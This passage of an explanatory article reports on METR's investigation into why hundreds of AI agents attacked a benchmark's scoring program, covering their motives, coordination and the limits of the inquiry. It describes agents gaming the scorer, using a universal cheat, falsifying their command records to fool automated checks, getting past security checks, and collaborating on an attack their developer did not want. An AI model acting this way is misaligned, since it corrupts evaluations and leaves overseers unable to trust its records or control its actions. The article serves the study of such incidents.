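METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the program that would score the agents' work, rather than by a wish to steal answers. To find out why agents joined, the investigators had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 that did so in the busiest hour and label the reasons in each. An agent could have several:

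| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer's code, information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agents had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 of the 100 and solutions or records for about 30. METR says the two were often hard to tell apart.

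The agents' earlier behavior also supports the conclusion, and this evidence doesn't rely on these labels. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours they found a cheat that worked on any task. They attacked even though they already had the answers. This resembles the test in which a researcher guarantees an outcome to see whether the agent still acts, and it suggests that the answers themselves weren't the aim. It doesn't rule out theft, because an agent that could produce the right answer might still have wanted someone else's worked solution to make its own look honest.

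The agents cared about looking honest because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check, so an investigator who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed, would have found the attack almost pointless. Even given their beliefs, the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help. Many just hoped to find something useful and share it.

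The same false belief explains much of the concealment. Agents developed ways to make their records show one command while the system ran another. In the reasoning METR examined, agents who discussed altering their records wanted to fool the automated scorer. They also often thought about getting past automated security checks, but seldom about deceiving people. Anyone who discovered the altered records would still naturally suspect that the agents were hiding from investigators.

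At least 96 transcripts, more than 7 per cent, contained false records of this kind, though all those the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents apparently didn't try to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. Since some of the recorded actions were false, the agents' private reasoning may have been better evidence than those records, although people usually trust actions over words because actions are harder to fake. The reasoning would become less reliable if models learned to write it for a reader, and even candid reasoning can leave out what actually produced a decision.

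### Whose attack it was

OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it wanted neither the attack nor the message board. The evidence does not suggest that the agents misunderstood their instructions. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often recognised that their actions were unintended, and found none that thought the attack was part of the task. One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it", while another judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

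Some of the aims seem to have belonged to the group. A quarter of the 100 agents joined at least partly because another agent had given them a job, and one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent that aimed only to pass itself would not normally do that, though several of the volunteers thought they could no longer pass.

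The attack took a good deal of planning, all of it done by the agents. An outsider who saw 700 attackers working together might therefore make the error Jervis described and infer that someone at OpenAI had sent them. Dismissing the attack as a malfunction would be just as misleading, since the agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and asked one another for permission. In one case, an agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

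### How far to trust the finding

METR is fairly confident about what the agents did but less confident about why. It calls its answers preliminary and says it didn't have time to carefully check the labels behind the figures on motive. The records ran to many millions of words, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of that model. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and one of its reports failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't sure they would have noticed if it had.

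They also couldn't rerun the main model. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI shut down and restricted access to after the incident. Nobody outside the company could rerun it from the moment it joined the attack, without its interest in the scorer, to see whether it would still join. One of the leading agents seemed to lose interest after it searched for a link between Hugging Face and the benchmark's programs and found none, as an agent would if the attack was only a means to an end. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

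The terms of the investigation matter too. OpenAI set the dates and could redact anything that wasn't public, though METR took no payment and says that no redaction affected its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The investigators admit that some of their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by concern over whether companies would invite outsiders in again. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the investigators to have the access that air-crash investigators get. OpenAI's own account is not a fully separate check, because its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed its analysis.

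In July, METR urged companies to investigate both the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder. The August investigation covered only the motives. If the agents were trying to get the answers, protecting the answers better might have prevented the attack. If they were trying to pass impossible tasks, removing those tasks or letting agents report them would make more sense. Neither change would help much if training had produced a model that attacks anything that keeps it from passing.

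Hugging Face could cut the agents off without knowing what they wanted, and it did so on 13 July, more than two weeks before the investigators first arrived at OpenAI. A government that receives a nuclear threat may have only minutes to decide whether to wait, back down or strike first, and its leaders' choice could depend on what the sender wants.
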